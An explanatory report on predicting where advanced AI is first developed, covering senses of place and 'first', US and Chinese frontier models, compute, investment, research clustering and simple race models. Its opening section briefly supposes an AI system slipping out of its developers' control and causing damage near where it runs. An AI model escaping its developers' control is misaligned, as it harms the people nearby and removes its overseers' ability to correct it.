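# Where advanced AI is first developed: predicting the place, and what takeoff speed has to do with it

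## What it means for a place to develop advanced AI first

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people or better. Forecasters and governments would like to know where such a system will first appear, and some of them think they can predict much of the answer from population, income and research spending. Testing that idea requires defining "where" and "first", because each has several meanings and a forecast can be right on one meaning and wrong on another.

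Much of the interest in where advanced AI is first developed comes from worry about power. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, describe a common concern that whoever gets there first could lock in an extreme advantage, which gives every contender a reason to hurry and to skimp on safety. A system that slips out of its developers' control might also do its first damage close to home, although in the worst scenarios the damage is global and distance gives no protection. Location also affects which laws apply. Fitzgerald and colleagues review one proposal to regulate the technology by international treaty and another to use American regulation, which works only for projects that American law can reach.

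These reasons point to different places. Power goes to whoever controls the system, an accident starts where the machines run, and more than one government may have a legal claim.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at roughly human level across most intellectual tasks. Fitzgerald and colleagues use a looser definition, which includes any AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and they note that a system could be general without being very sophisticated. "Advanced AI" is stricter, since it is defined by the work the system must be able to do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026), which runs US export controls, announced a rule on "super intelligence" chips in November, it meant the chips used for today's AI.

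Today's leading AI systems are models, which are large sets of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting its parameters. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run models, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Because capability is hard to rank, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database from a research group that tracks the field, counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This definition would exclude a model that got unusually good results from little compute.

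Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or to a much faster-growing economy. It might last days or decades, and it might happen inside one project or across much of the world. In 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected about 28 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence, with a range of roughly 8 to 117 months. If the middle figure is roughly right, other places would have more than two years to overtake the one that reached AGI first, so different countries could be first to reach AGI and superintelligence.

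### Five senses of place

The "place of development" of an AI system could be any of these:

- the headquarters of the company or institute that develops it
- the offices where its researchers work
- the data centres that train it
- the factories that make the chips
- the economy in which its large effects first appear

Chips are the least useful factor for predicting where advanced AI will be developed first. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute. The hardware will therefore very probably come from Taiwan whichever place wins, though a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. This dependence on Taiwan matters a great deal for who could interrupt the race.

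The economic effects of advanced AI may appear far from where it is developed. The United States produces more notable models than any other country but ranks 24th in AI adoption, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, according to a published summary of the full *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026). Adoption is a rough guide to economic effects at best, since people can use a tool widely without their economy growing any faster. Still, the answer to a question such as the one on the prediction market Manifold, about where an "AI revolution" begins, could depend on whether it means where the AI is developed or where its economic effects first appear.

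The other three senses often apply to the same place, but not always, and some of the exceptions involve the strongest contenders.

#### A London laboratory with a Californian owner

DeepMind is a large AI laboratory in London owned by Google, which is based in California. If DeepMind builds the first advanced AI, either Britain, where the laboratory is, or California, where its owner is, could count as the place that developed it first. Its researchers may also be in several countries, and it could train the model on computers in the United States.

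Fitzgerald and colleagues accurately list DeepMind as "a Google project based in London", but that description doesn't settle which place DeepMind should count toward. American export law has a firmer rule for the companies it restricts. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) applies to any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or certain other countries, even if the firm itself is elsewhere. Classifying DeepMind by its ultimate parent's headquarters would place it in California.

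Statisticians also use different rules to assign AI models to countries, though they draw on the same Epoch AI database. Stanford HAI credits a country with a model if at least one author of the paper introducing it is affiliated with an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. Epoch AI uses the developer's headquarters and classes joint work by developers from different countries as "Multinational". Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the authors' primary organisation.

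The number of models credited to Britain depends heavily on how they are counted. Stanford HAI lists one notable British model for 2025, while Epoch AI lists 42 large-scale models (those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP). These figures aren't comparable, because Epoch AI's is a running total over several years and uses different criteria for inclusion. Stanford HAI's separate count by organisation includes DeepMind's research under Google, which had twelve notable models in 2025. If DeepMind worked on more than one of those twelve, its London base had very little effect on the count by country.

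#### A model trained in a third country

By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to two unnamed people cited in The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The companies went abroad to use Nvidia chips that US rules kept out of China. They typically leased data centres owned and run by non-Chinese firms.

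The company behind such a run has its headquarters in China, trains the model in Malaysia or Singapore, and probably uses chips made in Taiwan. Different stages of training can also happen in different countries. Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of China, so when a Chinese client wants a model customised on its own data, the customisation has to be done there.

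Some Chinese developers have trained their models abroad, using chips there remotely. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. DeepSeek, however, trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the export bans and with help from Huawei.

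More than one government could have legal grounds to step in. Under international law, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) applied both principles to 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value, which the researchers use as a proxy for compute. The true share by value is uncertain because they could find no operator for 36% of the investment value. Under the two principles, three governments could claim jurisdiction over a data centre in Malaysia with an American operator and a Chinese customer. Whether a claim gives a government control depends, according to Richardson and colleagues, on enforcement power,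 existing agreements and whether the company cooperates.

The American rule of November 2026 is based on where the company using the computing power has its headquarters. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work over several sites. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* reports that most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most, because it gained the most from South-east Asia's building boom. If a country's only role in AI development is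 to host data centres, a US government decision can take that role away.

#### A training run split between sites

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across multiple data centres. Thomas Kurian, who runs the company's cloud business, told this to the trade publication DCD but would not say how many were used. The model therefore had no single training site, and outsiders do not have a list of the sites.

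The simplest way to split a training run between sites is to split the data. Each site processes its own share of a batch and works out how the parameters should change, then the sites combine their results and update the model together (Epoch AI, *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*). Google did this for Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, which for predicting location are a single place. Greater distances used to be impractical because the sites had to exchange so much information so often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google method that lets distant sites work more independently. In simulated runs over eight data centres, it cut the necessary bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. In a real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate regions of the United States, so the training took place in one country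 but not in any single city.

Some training runs have no single country either. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, reports an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors trained over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics chips with ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they pleased. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model, also trained over the internet by anyone who wanted to take part. The largest parameter counts that developers disclose are around a trillion, so these models are roughly a hundredth and a fourteenth of that size, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works at that scale. If it does, it may be impossible to name a place where a model was trained, though it will probably still be possible to say who organised the training and where they are.

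### Senses of "first"

A developer can be the first to invent a method, build a working system, announce it or deploy it widely. In recent AI history, different groups have achieved these firsts. University of Toronto researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that led much of the field to take deep learning seriously, in 2012. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on a transformer, to the general public in 2022. One could fairly name Toronto, Silicon Valley or San Francisco as the place where modern AI came first.

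Forecasting questions often bundle the stages. One on Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Under that wording a laboratory that built the system and kept quiet about it for a year could lose the title to a rival that was slower but talked. Another question on the site asks simply who will "develop" the first AGI. Announcement is a separate event with its own incentives, and Metaculus has treated it as one, by asking whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of release. (It did not.)

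Which stage of development to look at should depend on the reason for asking. Someone worried about power or accidents should look at when the system is built, since shifts in power and accidents could both begin before the public hears about it. Deployment matters more for jobs or growth. Who invented the method may matter least in either case, because people elsewhere can use published methods.

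### Continent, country, city, organisation

A forecast can name an organisation, a city or a country. If every organisation were in exactly one city, and every city in one country, a country's probability of being first would be the sum of the probabilities for its organisations, so a forecast of the larger unit would always be at least as likely to be right. In an invented example, four laboratories around San Francisco each have a 15% chance of being first, two elsewhere in the United States have 5% each, and the rest of the world shares the remaining 30%. The best guess at an organisation is then right 15% of the time, compared with 60% for the San Francisco area and 70% for the United States. Even a forecaster who knew that the San Francisco area would be first would name the wrong laboratory most of the time.

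Actual counts show the same pattern, though they may not be a good guide to a single future event. Of 95 notable models in 2025, Stanford HAI credits 50 to the United States and 19 to OpenAI, the organisation with the most. Widening the area does not always raise the count much. For example, adding Canada to the United States brings in one more model.

Whether a prediction is right can also depend on the date. Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have swapped first place in performance rankings several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. A prediction of "the United States or China" would have been right throughout that period, but "the United States" alone would have been right only in some months.

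Some organisations work in more than one country. Of the 72 active AGI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020, 20 were multinational, and six of those operated in both China and the United States. So a forecaster could also pick the right organisation but the wrong country, if the team that made the breakthrough worked in an office in another country.

In the rest of this report, unless stated otherwise, the place where advanced AI is first developed means the country and city of the organisation that develops it, at the time it builds the system. The definition uses the organisation's location because a training run can be spread across a continent, and the build date because it does not depend on what the company later tells the public. Some cases remain hard to settle, such as DeepMind, where there are still two cities to report, the laboratory's and its owner's.

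## Where frontier AI is built now, and why it gathers there

At the end of 2026 the companies with the most capable public models have their headquarters in the United States, mostly around San Francisco Bay. Their closest challengers are in Beijing and Hangzhou. The United States leads China by about 3% on some measures and by a factor of 23 on another.

### Frontier models

Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. Companies made 87 of the year's 95 notable models and universities working alone made one, so where models come from now depends mostly on where companies are. Epoch AI's staff judge which models are notable, using criteria such as record results, historical importance or many citations, and many models on the list were never near the frontier.

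The United States is further ahead among the most capable models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the frontier of this index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. However, the database lists DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the highest-scoring models of late 2025, under both the United States and Britain.

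The rankings shifted more in 2026. In April, the US government's AI testing centre estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In July, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on an index of AI models run by the company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had dropped to ninth by September because four American companies had released newer models.

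By November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its scoring in the meantime, which lowered the Chinese models' scores slightly. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and raises the possibility of a nine-month lag.

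So the lag was about seven months both before and after the excitement over Kimi K3. A ranking taken just after a Chinese release and before the next American ones will make the race look closer than it usually is.

Stanford HAI's counts by organisation give a rough idea of which cities the models come from. OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, had 26 notable models in 2025, nearly as many as all of China. Google, Meta and Nvidia, which have their headquarters further south in Silicon Valley, had another 17. These five companies, all within about an hour's drive of each other, account for 43 of the 95, although Google's total includes DeepMind's work in London. In China, three Hangzhou companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Ant Group) had 16. Five Beijing organisations, including ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and Tsinghua University, had 14, but this probably counts a few models twice because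 Z.ai and Tsinghua make some together.

Many of these organisations are new. The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues found more AGI projects in the United States than anywhere else, and its list included DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic started in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot started in 2023, too late to be included. The survey would have helped a forecaster predict the leading country six years later, but a forecast of the leading organisations based on it would have missed several of them.

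### Compute

Counting data centres is a poor way to measure compute. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, which would rank China behind Germany. It warns that these counts ignore how large the buildings are and what is in them.

Epoch AI follows the chips instead. From customs records it estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). The split by owner is more uneven. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while five American companies owned over 70%. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of around five million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit,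 so that it can add up chips of different makes.)

Much of the difference between 5% and 10% may come from smuggling, which the ownership figure leaves out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's share to roughly 8 or 9%.

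Neither figure shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location doesn't settle this, because customers can use many large systems remotely through the cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Chinese companies rent some of theirs abroad, and the 5% figure also leaves that out.

The gap between the largest American and Chinese sites is even wider than the gap between the national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that Colossus 2 has more than a million. The researchers checked satellite images for turning cooling-tower fans and parked cars, and combined this with what they knew about Huawei's chips.

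Horinger should grow by three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continues, Horinger would then have about 3% of the largest site's capacity. Developers can split a training run between sites, however, so national totals may be the better comparison.

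### Private investment

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

This is probably the most misleading of the large ratios. According to Quartz, the private figure significantly understates China's total spending because government "guidance funds" also invest in AI companies. In 2025 China announced a $138 billion state-backed fund, eleven times its private AI investment that year, though the fund also covers other technologies and will be spread over many years. Private investment also excludes what established companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue.

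Revenue is another way to measure the gap, and it doesn't depend on who the investors are. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. That ten-to-one gap is smaller than 23 to one, but it still leaves the American companies with far more to spend on the next model.

### Researchers

Stanford HAI's count of leading AI authors and inventors has 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Britain and Canada have a little over 30,000 each. The United States has kept its lead even though it now attracts far fewer newcomers. The company that supplied the data did not cover China, so this count can't be used to compare China with the United States. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, cites figures from The Economist that put those two countries ahead of all others in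 top AI researchers.

Having many researchers does not reliably lead to notable models, and a few hundred people with a very large amount of compute may matter more than tens of thousands without it. South Korea had five notable models in 2025 with about 6,000 researchers, an eighth as many as Germany, which is not among the leading countries for models. Switzerland and Singapore have the most researchers per person, about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants compared with 65 in the United States, but neither has a frontier laboratory.

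China leads in AI papers and patents. It produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, and its patent offices and inventors account for nearly three-quarters of the AI patents granted that year. But American patents receive more than half of all citations to AI patents.

### Chip fabrication

Taiwan dominates AI chip manufacturing but has no leading AI laboratory. South Korea has a similar role in memory. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, and its main makers are the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron.

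China is trying to build the whole supply chain at home but is far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's chips also provide less compute for each unit of memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

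Chip production matters more for how long the United States and China could each keep building frontier AI if trade stopped. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supply.

### Why the measures disagree

The table sets American figures from Stanford HAI and Epoch AI against the Chinese ones.

| Measure | United States | China | US figure divided by China's |
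|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 12 |
| Share of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 0.16 |

Most of the large American leads are in inputs, such as money and chips, and the leads in finished models are much smaller. One would expect this if each extra dollar or chip adds less than the one before and ideas spread more easily than hardware.

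China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. If American compute has grown at the world rate, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, it was at China's present level roughly 20 months ago. China's best models are only about seven months behind American ones, so Chinese developers are evidently doing something to make up for the shortage of compute.

In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the capabilities index, while xAI's Grok 3 scored 139 after a training run that used about 80 times as much compute. Part of Moonshot's efficiency came from good engineering, and part came from releasing its model nearly nine months later, when everyone knew more about how to train such models efficiently.

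Another part may be distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 three American security agencies said Chinese developers had done this aggressively with American models, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress. To the extent that the agencies are right, a seven-month lag is much better evidence of how quickly Chinese developers can follow than of whether they could develop a new capability first.

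The small percentage gaps, such as Stanford HAI's 2.7% for March 2026, depend on an arbitrary scale. In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI took this comparison from Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers and each model gets a rating like a chess player's. If the 2026 figure also comes from Arena, it is a lead of about 40 points between ratings near 1,500. Under the chess formula, the stronger model would then win 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)), or about 56%, of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing the win rate.

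A test with a maximum score also narrows the measured gap between the leaders. In autumn 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap between the two countries at 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more points. On the Artificial Analysis index about a month later, the best Chinese score was 28% below the best American one.

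A lag in months is less arbitrary, but it depends on how fast models are improving. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, or eight points on Epoch AI's index (Epoch AI). That implies progress of two points a month. If progress doubled to four points a month, the same eight-point gap would be a lag of two months.

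Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Patents seem a fair example, since China's enormous lead in them has not produced a frontier model.

The lag in months is the best of these measures for predicting who will be first, because being first is a question of timing. Its serious weakness is that outsiders compare only released models, so the rankings would not show that a developer had a much better unreleased model.

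### Why laboratories stay close together

The largest machines are in places like Tennessee and Inner Mongolia, where there is land and power, but the people who design the models are mostly in a few expensive cities. AI companies gathered in San Francisco while much of the rest of its economy was weak. About a third of the city's office space stood empty in 2024, after many companies had let their staff work from home. Since there was no general boom to follow, AI companies seem to have wanted to be near each other.

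Economists call the gains from locating near similar companies agglomeration economies, and Alfred Marshall described the main ones in 1890. The most obvious is a shared labour market. A company that needs someone who has trained very large models can find one quickly if hundreds live nearby. Employees can take a job at a risky startup because there are other employers nearby if it fails. Californian law helps, because the state's courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. For example, a group of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic in the same city.

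Nearby companies also learn from each other. Published papers describe what worked but rarely list the expensive training runs that failed, and people learn about those from former colleagues and friends. This informal knowledge has probably become more valuable as companies publish less. In 2020, developers released the training code for about half of notable models, but in 2025 they withheld it for 80 of the 95. Patents offer some evidence that knowledge stays local, since inventors in every country mostly cite patents from their own country. But companies in the same place also tend to work on the same things, which would produce the same pattern even if they didn't learn from each other.

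Finance is another reason frontier AI gathers where it does. Investors who have already backed several AI companies can judge a new one faster than a bank that has never seen one, and they can introduce its founders to their first employees and customers. These investors tend to prefer companies they can visit.

The benefits of clustering must outweigh the drawbacks, or laboratories would leave for somewhere cheaper. Rents and salaries rise as a cluster grows, and a company surrounded by rivals will lose some of its staff to them.

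#### How much proximity helps

Enrico Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, measured the benefits of clustering for about 110,000 American inventors, using patents from 1971 to 2007. Ten cities had about 70% of the inventors working in computer science. Talented people may prefer large clusters, which would make the clusters look productive even if they didn't help anyone invent more. Moretti therefore compared each inventor's output in different places, and found that inventors produced more patents, and more-cited ones, after moving to a city with more inventors in their field.

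He also studied Rochester, New York, which Kodak dominated until digital photography ruined its business after 1996. The city's high-tech cluster lost about half its size, and inventors there who worked for other companies, outside photography, became about a fifth less productive compared with inventors elsewhere. That is strong evidence for agglomeration, since these inventors had not moved and their own industries had not collapsed. However, the local slump could have hurt them in other ways, such as by making it harder to raise money.

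Moretti estimated that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents a year if every city had the same number of inventors in each field. This fairly small advantage from clustering seems to be enough to keep most of a field in ten cities, presumably because each person choosing where to live compares the cities as they are and cannot move everyone else.

#### Where deep learning settled

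Patents are an indirect measure of AI research. In *Deep learning, deep change*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) studied deep learning itself, the family of methods behind today's models. They took about 134,000 computer science papers from a popular preprint website, located them by their authors' institutions, and identified the deep learning papers using software that detects clusters of related words. Deep learning papers made up 3% of the total before 2012, the year of AlexNet, and 15% afterwards.

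They measured how specialised each country and region was in deep learning by dividing the field's share of local papers by its share of papers worldwide. If 20% of a region's papers are on deep learning, compared with 10% worldwide, the region scores 2. The measure adjusts for size, so a small place can score as high as California.

They expected a new technology to go through two phases. At first nobody knows which designs will work, so experience counts for little and newcomers have a chance. Once a standard design emerges, scale begins to matter and the industry concentrates in fewer places. The data broadly fit this pattern. The ten leading countries' share of highly cited deep learning papers fell sharply around 2012, then rose again. Oxfordshire became more than seven times as specialised as before, while specialisation fell in most European countries. But computer science as a whole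 showed a similar dip and recovery, so some of the change may only reflect more researchers starting to use the website. The evidence is firmer that deep learning was more geographically concentrated than the rest of computer science throughout the period.

The most useful result for prediction comes from a regression on 451 regions, which tested how well conditions before 2012 predicted specialisation afterwards. Early leaders kept a small advantage. Other things being equal, a region one standard deviation more specialised before 2012 was only about 0.13 standard deviations more specialised later. Regions did better when they combined related research with related companies, and research alone made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for that combination. Chinese regions were about 1.6 standard deviations more specialised than the other variables predicted.

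The full model explained only 16.5% of the variation between regions. Someone with all of this information in 2012 would have had little basis for predicting which regions would specialise in deep learning. They might still have predicted which would produce the most deep learning papers, since a region with many computer scientists can lead in output without being especially specialised.

Klinger and colleagues wondered in 2018 whether it was already getting too late for new places to establish themselves in AI. So far, that seems true of countries. They described China as rising, the United States as catching up after a slow start, and most of Europe as falling behind. In 2025, Europe had two notable models.

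#### How slowly the best jobs leave

Work on older technologies suggests that a recently formed cluster is unlikely to dissolve quickly. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025), Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues traced where new technologies began and where the related jobs went. They found phrases in patents that named new technologies, then looked for the same phrases in job advertisements and in companies' calls with investors. Two areas, Silicon Valley and the corridor between Washington and Boston, produced 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact.

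The jobs take around 50 years to disperse fully, and the less skilled ones go first. The places that pioneered a technology keep much of its highly skilled work for decades.

The fifty-year figure and China's seven-month lag are compatible because they measure different things. A competent laboratory on the other side of the world can reproduce a result soon after learning that it is possible, even if the next result comes from the same few cities as before.

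### A small model of how a cluster forms

A cluster can be very stable even if nobody could have predicted where it would form. A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how. Suppose two cities, A and B, have one AI laboratory each, and neither city has better universities, cheaper power or nicer weather. New laboratories arrive one at a time, and each chooses a city with probability proportional to the number of laboratories already there.

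The first newcomer chooses A or B with equal probability. If it chooses A, the count is 2 to 1, and the next newcomer chooses A with probability 2/3. After two arrivals the chance of 3 to 1 in favour of A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry the chance of 3 to 1 in favour of B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for an even split.

The same thing happens for any number of arrivals, n. Any particular order of arrivals in which k laboratories choose A and the rest choose B has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability that exactly k laboratories choose A is the product of the two, 1/(n + 1). This doesn't depend on k, so every final split is equally likely.

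After 98 arrivals there are 100 laboratories, and a split of 99 to 1 is exactly as likely as 50 to 50. In about half of all runs, one city ends up with at least 75 of the 100. An observer who saw only the result would probably look for whatever made that city special, even though nothing did.

Before the first laboratory arrives, a forecaster can do no better than a coin toss at predicting which city will lead. Once ten laboratories are split 7 to 3, the leading city has a 91% chance of being ahead in the long run. With 100 laboratories split 80 to 20, the next newcomer has an 80% chance of going to the leading city. After another 100 have arrived, that city's share will be between about 74% and 86% in roughly 95 runs out of 100. If every laboratory had the same chance of building advanced AI first, the leading city's chance of being first would equal its share of laboratories.

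The stability depends on a city's pull being exactly proportional to its size. If the pull grows faster than that, one city eventually takes almost every newcomer. If it grows more slowly, perhaps because rents are rising, the two cities drift back towards an even split. Moretti's results show that larger clusters make people more productive, but not which of these cases applies to AI.

Real cities also never start out equal. San Francisco was close to Silicon Valley's investors and programmers long before OpenAI existed, so a forecaster in 2010 could have done better than chance at choosing between it and an average city. It would have been much harder to choose between San Francisco and a city like Toronto, where researchers built AlexNet in 2012, or London, where DeepMind started in 2010.

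The present cluster is therefore a good guide to the next few years if advanced AI comes from methods the existing laboratories already know. If it needs something as new as deep learning was in 2012, experience with today's models would matter less and newcomers would again have a chance. But the incumbents would still have most of the chips and money, an advantage nobody in deep learning had in 2012.

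## The argument from population, income and research effort

Anyone trying to see more than a few years ahead needs something that changes more slowly than a list of leading laboratories, and the usual candidates are population, income and research spending. Two AI researchers, Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel, used reasoning of this kind to argue that China was a likely place. The argument has four premises:

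1. Breakthroughs arrive in proportion to effective research effort.
2. A country's effort depends on its population, education, income and the share of income it spends on research.
3. Forecasters can project these quantities to the date when advanced AI is likely to appear.
4. The country with the most effort is the likeliest to be first.

If breakthroughs arrive in proportion to research effort, doubling the effort doubles the chance of success in any year. This premise fails if researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) defend a version of it for AI in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They treat the rate of new ideas as the number of scientists multiplied by a constant discovery rate, and accept that this leaves out how people organise research.

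National totals determine AI research effort only if a fairly steady share of a country's people and money goes into AI. A rich, well-educated country can still spend its research budget on cars and medicines.

The working population is the easiest of these quantities to project, because most of the people who will be working in twenty years are already alive. Income growth over that period is hard to predict, and research productivity is even harder. The forecaster also needs a rough date for advanced AI, because the country with the most research effort in 2030 may not have the most in 2045.

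The rest of the argument implies, almost by arithmetic, that the country with the most research effort is the most likely to develop advanced AI first. But its chance could still be small, perhaps 15% if there are ten similar contenders.

### The race model

A simple model turns these premises into odds. Each contender has a constant success rate, λ, which is its chance per year of achieving the breakthrough while the race is still open:

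λ = researchers × resources per researcher × productivity

The probability that a contender is still trying after t years is e^(−λt). For the first contender to win at time t, it has to succeed at that moment while all its rivals are still trying. The probability density for this is λ₁e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × … × e^(−λₙt), or λ₁e^(−Λt), where Λ is the sum of all the rates. Integrating over all possible times gives λ₁/Λ. So, for any contender i:

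chance of being first = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Here are three invented countries:

| Country | Researchers | Yearly spending per researcher | Chance of success per $1 billion | Success rate per year | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 20,000 | $300,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 60% |
| Brevia | 40,000 | $100,000 | 0.375% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Corland | 5,000 | $200,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% |

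Brevia has twice as many researchers as Arden but half the chance of making the breakthrough first. The three rates add up to 5% a year, so the average wait for a breakthrough is 20 years.

Suppose Brevia's spending per researcher grows by 5% a year and nothing else changes. If nobody has succeeded after ten years, Arden's chance of being first has fallen to 50% and Brevia's has risen to 41%. After twenty years, Brevia leads by 53% to 40%. If the growth rate were 3% instead, Arden would still lead after twenty years, by 48% to 44%. An error of two percentage points in one growth rate is enough to change the favourite, and economists often make errors that large about fast-growing countries.

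The 53% is Brevia's chance if the race is still open in year 20, and there is only a 30% chance that it will be. At the start, Arden has a 36% chance of winning within the twenty years, Brevia 28% and Corland 6%. Arden is therefore more likely than Brevia to win over the whole period, although Brevia has the higher success rate in about the last five years.

#### Does money count as much as people?

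The race model treats doubling the money per researcher as equal to doubling the number of researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk's model does not. They estimate AI progress as

output = A × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

where A stands for productivity. They took the exponents from American research organisations, which spend about 80% of the value they add on staff. In this formula, doubling the researchers raises output by 74% and doubling the compute raises it by only 15%. This would explain why the number of AI papers and patents has doubled about every ten years while computing resources have doubled about every two. Scores on AI tests have improved much faster, however, with Douglas and Verstyuk's combined index doubling every two and a half to three years.

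With these exponents, and with spending per researcher standing in for compute per researcher, Brevia is the favourite in the invented race from the start, by 49% to 41%. The exponents come from 2017 data, and today's leading AI companies probably spend a much larger share of their money on compute, which would favour Arden again. Predicting the winner from national statistics first requires settling how much people and compute each matter, since China has more people and the United States has more chips.

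#### One lucky discovery or many steps?

A constant success rate means that a contender that has been trying for ten years is no closer to success than one that has just started. That assumption might be reasonable if success depended on a single lucky insight, but AI developers build on their earlier work.

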